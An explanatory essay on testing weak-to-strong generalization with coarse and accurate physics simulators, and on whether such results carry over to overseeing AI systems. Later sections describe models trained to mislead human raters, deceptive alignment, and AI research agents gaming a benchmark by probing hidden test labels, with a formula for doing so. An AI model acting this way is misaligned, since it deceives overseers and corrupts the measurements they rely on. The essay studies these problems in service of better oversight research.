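The costs in the table are ratios of the reference to the supervisor where researchers report enough to calculate one.

| Supervisor and reference | Type of error | Cost ratio | Trust in the reference | What researchers observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers solver: one solve per step, or repeated solves | Systematic, largest as the shock forms | Several solves to one | High for this error, but both solvers share the same grid error | Most networks beat the solver for part of the rollout |
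| PBE at low and high precision | Systematic in energies, closer to random in forces | About 120 for level 1 | High for PBE's own answer, not for real beryllium | Students beat the two least precise sets of force labels but copied constant energy errors |
| DFT and CCSD(T) | Systematic, from the functional | Not reported, and grows steeply with system size | High for small molecules, harder to check for solids | A student copied PBE's vibrations in diamond, and accurate labels improved them |
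| DFT and QMC for dense hydrogen | Systematic, from the functional | Not reported | Good, with small random and systematic errors | The PBE student beat PBE, but the vdW-DF student did worse than vdW-DF |
| Silicon formula with and without added noise | Random | None, because the noise is artificial | Exact | The student removed almost all the noise in the forces |
| Climate models and the observed Pacific | Systematic differences from the real ocean | None, because the reference is a record of the real ocean | High, but the record is short | Useful forecasts after fine-tuning on observations |
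| IllustrisTNG and SIMBA | Different assumptions about stars and black holes | Not a low- and high-fidelity pair | No agreed truth | Estimates from mass maps transferred, but those from single galaxies didn't |

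## What the student knows before it is supervised

The largest difference between the original weak-to-strong experiments and those with simulators is what the student knows before it sees any weak labels. The models that Burns and colleagues used as students had already learned from a vast amount of text, while most emulators start from random weights. Burns and colleagues argue that a model that can write complicated code should also be able to tell whether the code does what the user wanted, so they hoped the supervisor would only have to draw out this knowledge rather than teach the student anything new. An emulator that starts from random weights has no such knowledge, so it can beat its solver only through its structure and the way it trains.

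The student that could only fit powers beat the square-root program through a structural gain, because its design ruled out most other functions. A student that had learned about square roots from other data could instead recognize the task from a few labels between 0.9 and 1.1, then output 3 for 9. But if the program also labelled 9 as 5, the label would conflict with what this student knew, and training might overwrite that knowledge.

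### How much pretraining a student needs

*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested students at many stages of pretraining, using 154 saved versions of the language model Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. Each version learned to predict which chatbot replies are more helpful or less harmful, using labels from a smaller model such as Pythia-1B. This training adjusted only a final linear layer.

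The earliest versions of the student, including about the first 15 of Pythia, did not beat their supervisor. Later versions overtook it, then levelled off. Success depended closely on how well a linear classifier could read the correct answer from the pretrained model's internal activity. In one case, this accounted for about 90% of the variance in the students' performance.

Yao and colleagues conclude that pretraining is essential, but their proof covers only one kind of hard task, in which the correct answer depends on a single direction in the space of a very large number of input variables. A student with random weights starts almost at right angles to this direction and can't find it even with correct labels. Koehler and Thuerey's emulators didn't have this difficulty and learned their tasks from a few hundred examples. Yao and colleagues also acknowledge that a student without pretraining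 can beat its supervisor through regularization or the student's own structure.

The supervisor in this theory makes a systematic error by always using the same slightly wrong direction. If pretraining brings the student close enough to the correct direction, training on the weak labels can bring it closer still. The proof requires the student to start within about 0.6 to 6 degrees of the correct direction, depending on the network, though simulations worked from up to about 50 degrees away. With too much training, the simulated students drifted back towards their supervisor's error, so a pretrained student can still learn to copy it.

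### Measuring what the labels added

When a pretrained student beats its supervisor, its structure may still be the reason. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure how much a model learns from its labels. The method counts the bits needed to send the labels to someone who has a copy of the model and trains it in the same way. Labels the model already expects take fewer bits than surprising ones.

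Let $\ell_i$ be the number of bits for label $i$ just before the model trains on it, and $L$ the average number for a new label after training. For $n$ labels, the excess description length is

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} (\ell_i - L)$$

Suppose two students learn to answer yes-or-no questions from 1,000 labels. Both start by guessing, which takes 1 bit per label, and end at 0.1 bits per label. The first stays at 1 bit for 20 labels before dropping to 0.1, so its excess description length is $20 \times 0.9 = 18$ bits. The second takes 800 labels to drop, so its excess description length is 720 bits. Both end up predicting the labels equally well, but the first probably knew most of the task beforehand.

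This measure has a drawback in a weak-to-strong test, because a student that copies its supervisor's systematic errors will absorb more bits. Learning those errors helps it predict new labels, whereas random errors don't help and so add almost nothing to the measure. Researchers would therefore need to report the copying coefficient as well. An emulator would also have to predict a probability for each possible output instead of a single value.

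Burns and colleagues examined the student's internal activations instead. On some of their language tasks, a linear classifier trained on true labels could read the correct answer from the pretrained model with 72% accuracy. Fine-tuning the whole model on true labels gave 82%. When they fine-tuned the model on weak labels before training the linear classifier on true ones, the classifier reached 78%. The weak labels had made the correct answers easier to read, even though some were wrong. The same check would work for an emulator, as long as the high-fidelity answers are used to train only the linear readout, not the student.

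### Students pretrained on other equations

An emulator can gain prior knowledge by training on other equations. For example, a student could learn from accurate simulations of several kinds of flow before it sees the Burgers equation. Researchers would then fine-tune it on labels from the low-fidelity Burgers solver, including late states in which the solver misplaces the shock. They would also train a network with the same architecture but random initial weights on the same labels. If the pretrained student places the shock more accurately than the solver does, and the other network does not, the student's prior knowledge is probably the reason.

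Foundation models for differential equations could serve as such students. *MORPH* (2025) describes a 27-million-parameter network pretrained on six sets of flow simulations. After fine-tuning on 128 simulations of a new flow, the network gave stable rollouts with limited growth in error. But the training and test simulations came from the same dataset, so the labels contained no solver error for the student to overcome.

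Fine-tuning can fail even with labels like these. *Application of PDE emulators for a multi-material, multi-physics simulation problem* (2026) tested SPUS, a network pretrained on simulations with 128 by 128 grid points, 21 time steps and five quantities per point. The new problem had 1,120 by 400 points, 101 steps and eight quantities, and the researchers fine-tuned SPUS on only 38 simulations, 1% of the available training data. When SPUS predicted one step at a time, its rollouts had large errors even at early steps. If the labels had come from a low-fidelity supervisor, researchers might have blamed them for the failure. A ceiling that starts from the same pretrained network would show whether the labels were the cause.

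*Physics-informed fine-tuning of foundation models for partial differential equations* reports that a pretrained model can adapt to a new problem using the governing equation instead of labelled solutions. The experiments cover the relatively simple Poisson and Helmholtz equations. In a weak-to-strong test, the full equation would reveal the correct answer to the student, so this method can't replace fine-tuning on low-fidelity labels.

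Pretraining can also use unlabelled physical data. Burns and colleagues tried something similar on reward modelling. They first trained the student to predict the text of chatbot replies, without showing it which ones people preferred, and PGR rose by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. They warn that some replies may have come from people or stronger models, which could have made the task easier.

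A fluid emulator could learn in a similar way by filling in missing parts of single snapshots. Researchers would have to shuffle the snapshots, because in time order, each one is the correct label for the one before it. Even from shuffled snapshots of a high-fidelity run, the student would learn what correct shocks look like, but not where a given wave will form one.

### Potentials trained on several levels of accuracy

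Chemists already train interatomic potentials on data from several quantum methods. Batatia, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Cross Learning between Electronic Structure Theories*, fine-tuned a single potential on crystals, surfaces and molecules labelled at different levels of theory, and it performed well across several areas of chemistry. *Cross-functional transferability in universal machine learning interatomic potentials* (2025) finds no clear evidence that any one way of combining such data is consistently best.

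Researchers usually pretrain on plentiful low-fidelity labels and then fine-tune on a few accurate ones. *Understanding multi-fidelity training of machine-learned force-fields* (2025) investigates why this works. A weak-to-strong test would reverse the order. For example, a student potential could learn first from CCSD(T) labels for small molecules and then from PBE labels for diamond. PBE underestimates the frequencies of diamond's fastest vibrations. If the student's frequencies were closer than PBE's to the correct values, it would have applied what it learned from the molecules. If they matched PBE's, either the PBE labels overwrote that knowledge or it never applied to diamond.

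Some potentials take the quantum method as an extra input, so one network can imitate several methods. Researchers could mark the diamond labels as PBE and request a CCSD(T) prediction. This would test whether low-fidelity labels help the network use what it learned from more accurate methods. But it would be easier than Burns and colleagues' test, in which the student's inputs didn't indicate that its labels were weak. To match that test, researchers would have to mark the PBE labels as CCSD(T).

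Dral, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Can Machine Learning Potentials Be More Accurate Than the Methods They Are Trained On?*, built a potential that was more accurate than all of its supervisors. They trained it on ammonia, using four quantum methods up to CCSD(T). Each method used a smaller and a larger basis set, which is the set of mathematical functions that describe the electrons. After training, they put the potential's predictions into a standard extrapolation formula:

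$$E \approx E_{\text{MP2}}^{\infty} + \left(E_{\text{CCSD(T)}}^{\text{small}} - E_{\text{MP2}}^{\text{small}}\right)$$

MP2 is less accurate than CCSD(T) but needs much less computation. The first term uses both basis sets to estimate the MP2 result for an infinitely large basis set. The bracket adds the difference between CCSD(T) and MP2 in the smaller basis set.

The average error against a more accurate reference was 0.017 kcal/mol, compared with 0.085 for the best method in the training data, a superiority ratio of 0.2. However, the same formula had an error of only 0.010 when Dral and colleagues applied it to actual quantum calculations. The improvement therefore came from a formula chemists already had, and the network lost a little of that improvement. The training data also included CCSD(T), so this supervision was far from weak.

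Their second demonstration concerns a proton moving within a malonaldehyde molecule. They trained a potential on three density functionals that differ in a single number, then picked an intermediate value for that number. The energy barrier for the proton's move was off by 0.05 kcal/mol, compared with 1.23 for the best of the three functionals. But they picked the value by matching the barrier to two CCSD(T) energies. This wouldn't be allowed in a weak-to-strong test, because it uses the reference to tune the student.

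### Language models that have read the physics

A language model's pretraining data may include the equation, textbook accounts of its solutions and warnings about coarse solvers. Researchers could fine-tune this model, the student, on written questions, such as whether a shock will have passed a certain point by a certain time. They would take the training answers from the low-fidelity simulator and the test answers from the high-fidelity one. Fine-tuning would count as drawing out the student's prior knowledge if the student disagreed with the low-fidelity simulator where that simulator was wrong, and a model pretrained without the relevant material did not.

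The questions would need careful wording. Suppose the labels come from a pendulum simulator without friction. The student model has probably read about both ideal and real pendulums, and the labels fit the ideal ones perfectly. If it learns to describe an ideal pendulum, it might have misidentified the task. Specifying in each question that the pendulum swings through air would make the test fairer, because the correct answer would then follow from the question.

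*World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) shows that this kind of training is feasible with exact labels. Fine-tuning a language model on results from many simulators written as code improved its performance on simulators it hadn't seen. Generating the labels with less accurate simulators would turn this into a weak-to-strong experiment.

*DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) used labels that do contain errors. One question, for example, is whether reducing the activity of one gene in a certain type of cell affects another gene. A language model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and the student, based on Qwen3-4B, learns to score each step of the reasoning. Checking the steps would take experts too long, so other language models supplied the labels. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, judged each step. Smaller models continued the reasoning from that step, and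 the researchers measured how often they reached the correct answer. The majority verdict was used as the label.

To test the student, Chan and colleagues generated eight chains of reasoning for each question and kept the one to which the student gave the highest score. The table gives results for a cell type absent from the student's training. F1 is a score out of 100 that accounts for both false alarms and missed effects.

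| How the answer was chosen | F1 |
|---|---|
| One answer from the model | 53.2 |
| Majority vote among several answers | 55.6 |
| Student trained on all 351,000 examples | 64.0 |
| Student trained on 100,000 selected examples | about 64.5 |

The selected examples contained a balanced mix of steps on which the labellers agreed and disagreed. In another test, Chan and colleagues kept only the labels for steps where the labellers agreed with each other, both on that step and on similar ones. The student did almost as well with these labels, which made up 62% of the total.

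The student was clearly useful, but these scores don't show that it became better than its supervisors. The labelling models were given the correct final answer, which the student doesn't get when it scores new reasoning. The main judge also has eight times as many parameters as the student. No expert labelled the steps, so there is no ceiling to compare the student against, and nobody can check whether it judges steps more accurately than its supervisors did.

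Chan and colleagues suggest that pretraining helps the student predict whether a gene's activity will rise or fall, because biological texts contain clues about this. They didn't test a student without pretraining, so its contribution is unknown. They also tested their student on answers from RBIO1, a language model that Istrate and colleagues had trained using biological world models to check its answers. RBIO1's training is closer to a simulator supervising a language model. Using the student to choose among RBIO1's answers raised F1 from 56.6 to 70.6, but this measures the benefit of the student's scoring, not whether RBIO1 had surpassed the world models used to train it.

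### When the student has already seen the answers

Those biological texts may also contain some of the answers, a problem Burns and colleagues call pretraining leakage. If a student has already seen the answers, or something close to them, supervision may only need to prompt recall. Burns and colleagues expect knowledge that a model has never seen written down to be harder to draw out, so leakage could make their results too optimistic.

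Burns and colleagues made an early attempt to avoid this problem with images. The supervisor was AlexNet, an older image classifier, which labelled 40,000 photographs from the ImageNet dataset. The students used two networks pretrained with DINO, a method that learns from images without labels. They kept these networks fixed, trained only a linear classifier on top of each, and tested the classifiers on another 10,000 photographs.

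| Student network | Supervisor's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Ceiling's accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

Both students beat AlexNet, although neither network had seen a category label during pretraining. ViT-B/8 was more accurate but recovered a smaller share of the gap, because its ceiling was much higher. The two PGRs aren't strictly comparable, because ResNet-50 trained for 20 epochs and ViT-B/8 for only five, and shorter training can reduce copying.

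Simulators allow stricter control over what the student already knows, because researchers can generate all the pretraining data themselves. They can record the equation, solver, grid and starting state for every example, and leave out anything too close to the test. They can't do this for a language model trained on much of the internet, but they could make up an arbitrary force law that is unlikely to appear in any text and write simulators for it.

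Removing every file labelled "Burgers" from the pretraining data may not be enough. A weak sound wave travelling in one direction through a gas approximately follows the Burgers equation, so gas simulations may contain similar shocks. Researchers should also compare the test states with the most similar pretraining states.

An audit should look for the supervisor's errors as well as for correct answers. *PDEformer-2* (2025) generated data with Dedalus and FEniCSx and analysed artifacts from Dedalus. If the pretraining data and the weak labels contain similar artifacts, the student may learn them before supervision begins.

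### A two-by-two design

An experiment with four students could separate structural gains, prior knowledge and leakage. The students would differ in whether they had trained on other equations and whether they had seen high-fidelity solutions of the test equation, with one student for each combination.

| | No high-fidelity solutions of the test equation | High-fidelity solutions of the test equation |
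|---|---|---|
| **No other equations** | Random weights | Pretrained on the test equation only |
| **Other equations** | Pretrained on related physics only | Pretrained on both |

The top right student is needed because a network with no pretraining at all can't have seen any solutions. Its pretraining solutions should start from different states than the test does. All four students have the same design and then train on the same low-fidelity labels, including some that are badly wrong. Their results could form several patterns:

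| Students that beat the supervisor | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| All four, by similar amounts | The gain is structural, and pretraining adds little |
| Only the two that saw other equations | The labels drew out knowledge of related physics |
| Only the two that saw the test equation | The students relied on solutions they had already seen |
| Only the one that saw both | The student needed related physics to make use of the solutions |
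| None | The students lacked useful knowledge, or the labels overwrote it |

Researchers should also test each student before fine-tuning. If its accuracy is the same afterwards, training on the weak labels elicited no knowledge. Low initial accuracy is harder to interpret. A student that has seen only other equations can't know which equation the test uses, so it may do badly even if it has relevant knowledge. A linear readout would help to show whether it has that knowledge.

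Each student needs its own ceiling, because pretraining can improve a network regardless of the labels it is later trained on. Suppose the supervisor's error is 1.0. A student that starts from random weights has an error of 0.9 and a ceiling of 0.5, which gives a PGR of 0.2. A pretrained student has an error of 0.8 and a ceiling of 0.2, which gives a PGR of 0.25. The pretrained student is more accurate, but it has recovered only a slightly larger share of the gap between the supervisor's error and its own ceiling.

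Pretraining may also help by giving the network better starting weights, even if the physics it learned was inaccurate. Researchers could check this by pretraining a fifth student on low-fidelity solutions to the same other equations. If it did as well as the student that learned from accurate solutions, accurate physics would not explain the gain.

The students would probably need to be larger than those in the Burgers experiment, because a network with about 27,000 parameters may be too small to retain several equations. The MORPH network has a thousand times as many parameters.

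## Whether the results would carry over to overseeing AI systems

People who oversee an AI system have little in common with a coarse solver, so a simulator test may have no bearing on human oversight. Burns and colleagues suggest that a test is a good stand-in for the real problem if its results don't depend on assumptions that will fail once AI systems are more capable than people.

### The case for transfer

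In both settings, training pushes a capable learner to match labels that contain repeatable mistakes. The theoretical results don't depend on where the mistakes come from. Charikar and colleagues' theorem applies to any supervisor, and Li and Cai's formula depends on how much of the error the student can represent. If a rater always scores long answers half a point too high, the error is a fixed function of the answer, just as the square-root program's error is a fixed function of its input. A student that can represent the rater's error and has enough ratings will learn it.

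Students copied errors they could represent both when small classifiers supervised larger ones on science questions and when DFT energies for beryllium were too high by a constant. If this happens in fields as different as language and chemistry, it probably happens with human ratings too.

Simulators also allow experiments that would be impossible with people, since nobody can double a doctor's errors without changing the rest of their judgment. An engineer can double a solver's error, change its shape or remove it while keeping everything else the same, then measure the error at every test point. Burns and colleagues list the effect of different errors in weak labels among the open questions.

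Simulators can also provide correct answers that people could not judge unaided. A fine enough simulation can compute a wing's drag to three digits, which nobody could do by looking at the wing. In the reward-modelling task of Burns and colleagues, the "true" labels were people's own choices between chatbot replies, so a perfect student would only have matched human raters.

### How human raters err

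Human ratings are much less orderly than a numerical scheme's errors, which follow a known formula.

A person's ratings are often inconsistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared the scores that the same person gave to pairs of similar prompts in each of two widely used datasets. The typical rater's scores differed by 15 points or more on over half of the pairs in one dataset and about a third in the other. Training on many ratings will average out these differences if they are random, but a student could learn them if they depend on small changes in wording.

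Experts disagree too. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to rate 360 AI replies to messages about mental health. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and near 0 when their ratings have little in common. The correlation ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the minimum of 0.40 that researchers usually want. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm. Some consistently gave higher ratings than others, by up to 1.69 points on a five-point scale.

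In interviews, the psychiatrists explained their ratings by describing different approaches to their work, such as putting safety first or keeping the person engaged. Averaging doesn't remove this kind of disagreement. If one psychiatrist rates a reply 5 and another rates it 2, a student trained on both ratings learns 3.5, which neither psychiatrist thinks is right. With only three raters, the study can't show how common each approach is, but it shows that trained experts can differ systematically.

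Other errors come from what people notice. According to *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators of chatbot answers tended to treat dense text and many references as signs of quality, even when the references weren't credible. A student could easily learn this error because both features are easy to detect. Burns and colleagues saw students quickly learn errors that depended on the length of the question. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts caught only 44% of the mistakes planted in an AI system's assessments of teaching videos.

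People may also prefer answers that please them, but this error is weaker and less uniform than researchers often assume. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, used a language model to grade how strongly chatbot replies validated the user's claims. The gap in the table, in percentage points, is the share of comparisons in which the preferred reply was more validating minus the share in which it was less validating.

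| Dataset | Who chose the reply | Gap overall | Gap for invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers acting as the user | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of an open website | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The last column matters more, because validating a correct claim is not a mistake. Website users often preferred replies that endorsed an invalid claim, while the annotators in five countries slightly preferred replies that didn't. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference depends on who does the rating, which examples they see and what the researchers ask them to judge. A single coarse solver could represent only one of these groups. Several solvers with different shortcuts would match the variety of raters more closely.

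A chatbot that flatters its users may not have learned to do so from raters. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models after each stage of training. After the models had learned from example answers, but before any preference training, their scores for flattery and undue agreement were already at least 92% as high as after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons. This makes it hard to infer human supervisors' errors from a finished model's behaviour.

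### Errors that grow during training

A solver gives the same label for a given input no matter how long the student trains, whereas a person supervising a chatbot reads its answers, which can change the person's mind.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) measured how often people misjudged a model's answers before and after human-feedback training. Their error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5% on one question-answering task and from 31.3% to 45.7% on programming. The training made wrong answers more convincing, so the supervisor's error was partly a result of training the student.

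More capable systems may have a larger effect. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports experiments with 6,923 people, in which AI systems were more persuasive than professional canvassers and world-championship debaters. The AI systems' advantage seemed to come from quickly supplying more information. After coaching, the human experts could match an AI system that had to write at human speed and length.

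Researchers could add part of this problem to a simulator test by letting the student choose what the solver evaluates. For example, a student could design wings and be rewarded for the lift predicted by a simulator that ignores viscosity. If a real wing tilts too steeply, it stalls: the air separates from its upper surface and the lift drops. The simulator doesn't predict this, so the student would learn to tilt the wing too far. A more accurate simulator could then measure the lost lift. This would test whether a student exploits a mistake its supervisor already makes, but not whether it can persuade a supervisor into a new one.

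Small language models are imperfect substitutes for people too. In a debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a judge picks one. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on unfamiliar topics in science and technology. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, but the results for AI judges were mixed. In one set of tests, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that wasn't quite statistically significant.

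These two AI judges had much less room to improve than the human judges, because about half of the humans, by design, started with a false belief about the topic. Even so, a method that helps human supervisors may not help AI supervisors, and vice versa. The difference between human and AI supervisors is therefore an objection to the original weak-to-strong experiments as well as to simulators.

The choice of language models may also matter more over time. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that more capable ones make more similar mistakes, even after adjusting for accuracy. They also found that students gained less from supervisors that made similar mistakes, so results from today's pairs of models may not hold for future pairs. A solver and a network with random weights have no shared training that would make their mistakes similar.

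### A student that knows its supervisor

An AI system trained on human text learns a great deal about what people believe and how they argue. Burns and colleagues expect future models to be very good at predicting what a human would say. If people train such a model on their own judgments, it may simply predict those judgments, including the mistakes. Burns and colleagues call this problem imitation saliency, meaning that imitation of the supervisor is already prominent in what the model has learned.

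The students in Burns and colleagues' experiments had never trained to predict the outputs of small language models, and the larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes. Burns and colleagues warn that this may have made their results too optimistic. The gains almost disappeared when they wrote the supervisor's answer into the prompt.

A network that starts from random weights has no model of its solver, so it is even further from the real problem in this respect. It has to learn the solver's rule from the labels, though it may do so quickly if the rule is simple.

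The square-root program shows why it is dangerous for a student to know in advance how its supervisor works. Suppose a student already knows both the true square root and the program's formula, $(1+a)/2$. For inputs between 0.9 and 1.1, the two are almost equal, so the labels barely distinguish them. But a single label of 5 for the input 9 is enough to make the student choose the formula, since the true root is 3. More labels won't lead it back to the true square root, because the formula fits all of them exactly.

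Human ratings create the same problem when people's mistakes are predictable. A model that predicts the rater will fit the ratings at least as well as a model that predicts the truth. The student can still learn to predict the truth if it has few labels, or if another part of training favours the truth, as the confidence loss is meant to do.

A simulator test could include this problem by pretraining students to predict the low-fidelity solver. Three students would be enough for a first experiment, all with the same design and the same number of pretraining examples:

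- One learns only from accurate simulations of other equations.
- One learns from a mixture of accurate simulations and output from the solver that will later supervise it, again for other equations.
- One learns from a similar mixture, but with output from a different coarse solver whose errors are about as large and have a different shape.

During pretraining, an extra input would indicate which simulator produced each example, so that a student could learn both behaviours. Researchers would then leave this input blank and train all three students on the same low-fidelity labels for the test equation.

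If the student pretrained to predict its supervisor has the highest copying coefficient, familiarity with that supervisor is probably the reason. If both students with mixed pretraining copy more than the first student, exposure to inaccurate simulations in general would explain the difference. The researchers should check that the second student can predict its supervisor before they fine-tune it, because otherwise a low copying coefficient might only mean that the pretraining failed.

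This would still be a mild version of the problem, because a coarse solver follows one short rule, while a model of a human supervisor could include what that person wants to hear, which mistakes they overlook and when they are likely to check.

### Questions without one right answer

The Burgers problem has one correct solution for a given equation and starting state, but many of the judgments people make about AI systems have no single correct answer. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) argues that clinical judgment rarely has a single uncontested truth, and that disagreement between qualified raters can reflect real ambiguity.

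PGR stops being meaningful in such cases. Suppose a supervisor rates a reply 3, the student rates it 4, and the ceiling's rating is correct. If the correct rating is 5, the supervisor's error is 2, the student's is 1, and PGR is 0.5. If the correct rating is 2, the errors are 1 and 2, and PGR is −1. Two psychiatrists who rated the reply 5 and 2 would therefore disagree about whether the student had improved on its supervisor.

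Some of the questions people might want a superhuman model to answer resemble questions in physics. One that Burns and colleagues list is whether a piece of code has serious security holes. Code either has a particular hole or doesn't, even if nobody has found it yet, so results from simulators should transfer better to this question than to whether a reply is kind or whether an action's benefits justify its risks.

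Honesty poses another difficulty, because Burns and colleagues define it as reporting what one believes, which is different from reporting what is true. A high-fidelity simulator can show that a network's prediction is false, but it can't show whether the network had a better prediction that it didn't give. Researchers would have to look for such a prediction in the network's internal activity.

In their original weak-to-strong plan, Burns and colleagues also avoid some of these questions by making two assumptions that a simulator test can't check. They assume that concepts such as honesty come naturally to a superhuman model, and that developers can avoid the worst outcomes without first settling hard questions about human values.

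### A student with something to gain

An emulator predicts the next fluid state from the current one. It has nothing to gain or lose from its score, and its input doesn't indicate whether anyone will check the result. A poor prediction is therefore a sign of limited ability, limited data or a bad label.

A capable AI system might behave well because it expects to be checked. Researchers call a model deceptively aligned if it does what its trainers want during training in order to pursue other goals later. Such a model could agree with its supervisors and even correct their mistakes while they were watching, then behave differently after release. A high PGR would not distinguish it from a trustworthy model, because both would give the same answers on the test.

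The language-model experiments don't address this problem either. Burns and colleagues explicitly assume that pretrained models will be intelligent but have no long-term goals, and so won't be deceptive before fine-tuning. If that assumption is wrong, better labels or a student that copies fewer errors won't be enough.

Researchers could train an emulator to give different outputs when an input marks the run as a test. This might help them try out ways of detecting such behaviour. But they would have trained the behaviour in deliberately, so the experiment couldn't show whether weak supervision produces or prevents it.

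### Whether results carry over between language tasks

Results often don't carry over even from one language-model task to another, which is a smaller step than from fluids to chatbots. The table shows how two findings of Burns and colleagues changed with the task. In bootstrapping, a small model supervises a slightly larger one, which then supervises an even larger one.

| Task | PGR as the student gets larger | Effect of bootstrapping |
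|---|---|---|
| Language classification | Rises | Small improvement |
| Chess puzzles | Falls | Clear improvement, especially for large students |
| Reward modelling | Remains low | No improvement |

Burns and colleagues found no method that worked consistently across tasks. Someone who had studied only chess would have recommended bootstrapping and expected larger students to do worse, although the classification tasks showed the opposite trend. Burns and colleagues also don't know why reward modelling went so much worse.

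Results also change with the choice of models. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) trained two pairs of models on the same text classification task, then tested them on a different kind of text.

| Method | PGR, Llama pair | PGR, Qwen pair |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| Confidence loss | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| V-sup | −0.07 | 0.21 |
| RAVEN, with three supervisors | 0.75 | 0.86 |

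The confidence loss, which worked well for Burns and colleagues, did worse than plain fine-tuning for both pairs. RAVEN was the best method for both, so some results carried over. The supervisors and ceilings were only about four percentage points apart in accuracy, so these PGRs are sensitive to small changes in accuracy.

### Anthropic's automated researchers

The most thorough recent test of whether methods carry over comes from Wen and colleagues' study, in which AI agents raised PGR from 0.23 to 0.97 on chat preferences. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, which has about eight times as many parameters. These models are small enough to train in under two hours.

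The nine agents each received a different, deliberately vague direction, such as reweighting the training data. They ran their own experiments and shared their findings on a forum. They worked for a total of 800 hours and cost about $18,000. Anthropic reports that without different starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and reached only about three times the human researchers' PGR.

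Wen and colleagues then tried two of the agents' methods on new tasks, in which the student had to judge whether solutions to mathematics and coding problems were correct. They could adjust each method's settings but not change its components.

| Method | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Best method | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second method | 0.75 | Worse than no improvement |

The second method relied on the answers the student gave before training. These were much less accurate for coding than for mathematics, which probably explains the failure. The best method recovered only about half as much of the gap on coding as on chat, though this was still double the human baseline.

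The next trial used Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system. The method tested estimates which of the supervisor's labels are wrong, partly from the student's own initial preferences, then corrects them and retrains the student. It had a PGR of 0.78 on the small models, but it improved Sonnet 4's score by 0.5 points, which was within the range of chance. Anthropic's summary calls the method the agents' most effective, but the full study describes it only as one of the best.

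Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to draw out the larger model's preferences properly, because they made it choose between two replies without reasoning first. Their trial shows that a high PGR on small models doesn't guarantee a useful gain on a large one. They tried only one method, so the others might still work.

The agents also tried to game the score in ways that none of the researchers had predicted:

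- On mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, and ignored the supervisor.
- On coding, agents grouped solutions by the model that had written them, because some models were right more often.
- Some agents trained with many random seeds and kept the one with the best test score.
- Agents worked out hidden test labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose.

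Limiting submissions stopped this only when the limit was very strict, around 10 over hundreds of hours. Testing on a different kind of problem didn't expose the shortcuts on mathematics and coding either, because they also worked on that kind of problem. Wen and colleagues admit that their test set had in effect become a validation set. The 0.97 is therefore probably too high, and the results on new tasks are better evidence.

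A simulator test would be even easier to game in this way. Suppose a scoring server returns the total squared error over all test points. An agent changes one prediction from $p$ to $p+d$ and sees the total change by $\Delta$. The hidden correct value is then

$$y = p - \frac{\Delta - d^2}{2d}$$

For example, an agent that predicts 5 for the root of 9 could change its prediction to 6. The squared error rises from 4 to 9, so $\Delta = 5$ and the formula gives $y = 3$. Two submissions therefore reveal an exact number, whereas the same trick on a yes-or-no question reveals only which of two answers is correct. Researchers who let agents search for better methods should keep a second set of test inputs, and ideally a second pair of simulators, that the agents can never query.

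### What a simulator result could support

A simulator test could refute a general claim about a training method. For example, the claim that a method stops students from copying any systematic error is false if a student trained with it still copies the error of even one solver. But the test has to meet the conditions the method assumes. A method that relies on the student's prior knowledge should fail when the student starts from random weights, and that failure would be little evidence of how the method would work on a large language model.

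Simulator results could also support claims about which errors are easy to copy. Suppose students copied most of a solver error that changed gradually with the input, but little of an equally large error that changed erratically. Researchers could then add both kinds of error to real human ratings (the gradual one might be a bonus that grows with the length of an answer) and see whether language models respond the same way. If they did, developers would have a good reason to look for gradual biases in their raters first. Developers could not carry over the PGR itself, which already differs greatly between chess and chatbot replies.

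No PGR from a simulator could establish that a deployed AI system is safe. The score is an average over chosen test inputs, measured with a supervisor that can't be persuaded and a student that has nothing to gain from deception. Burns and colleagues write that even strong benchmark results on language models wouldn't justify as much trust as superhuman systems will require. They want researchers to understand when and why a method works, and simulators can help with that.

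An experiment with human supervisors would be a useful next step. Burns and colleagues suggest checking their results by having children of about eight or nine supervise today's strongest models. A similar test could use adults without training in physics, who would predict, for example, where a thrown object will land or how water will flow around an obstacle. A pretrained model would learn from their predictions, and a high-fidelity simulator would supply the correct answers for scoring it.

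The errors would then be real human errors, and the correct answers would still be known. The model could also explain its predictions to people before they labelled the next set of problems. Checking their labels against the simulator would show whether the explanations made the labels more or less accurate.
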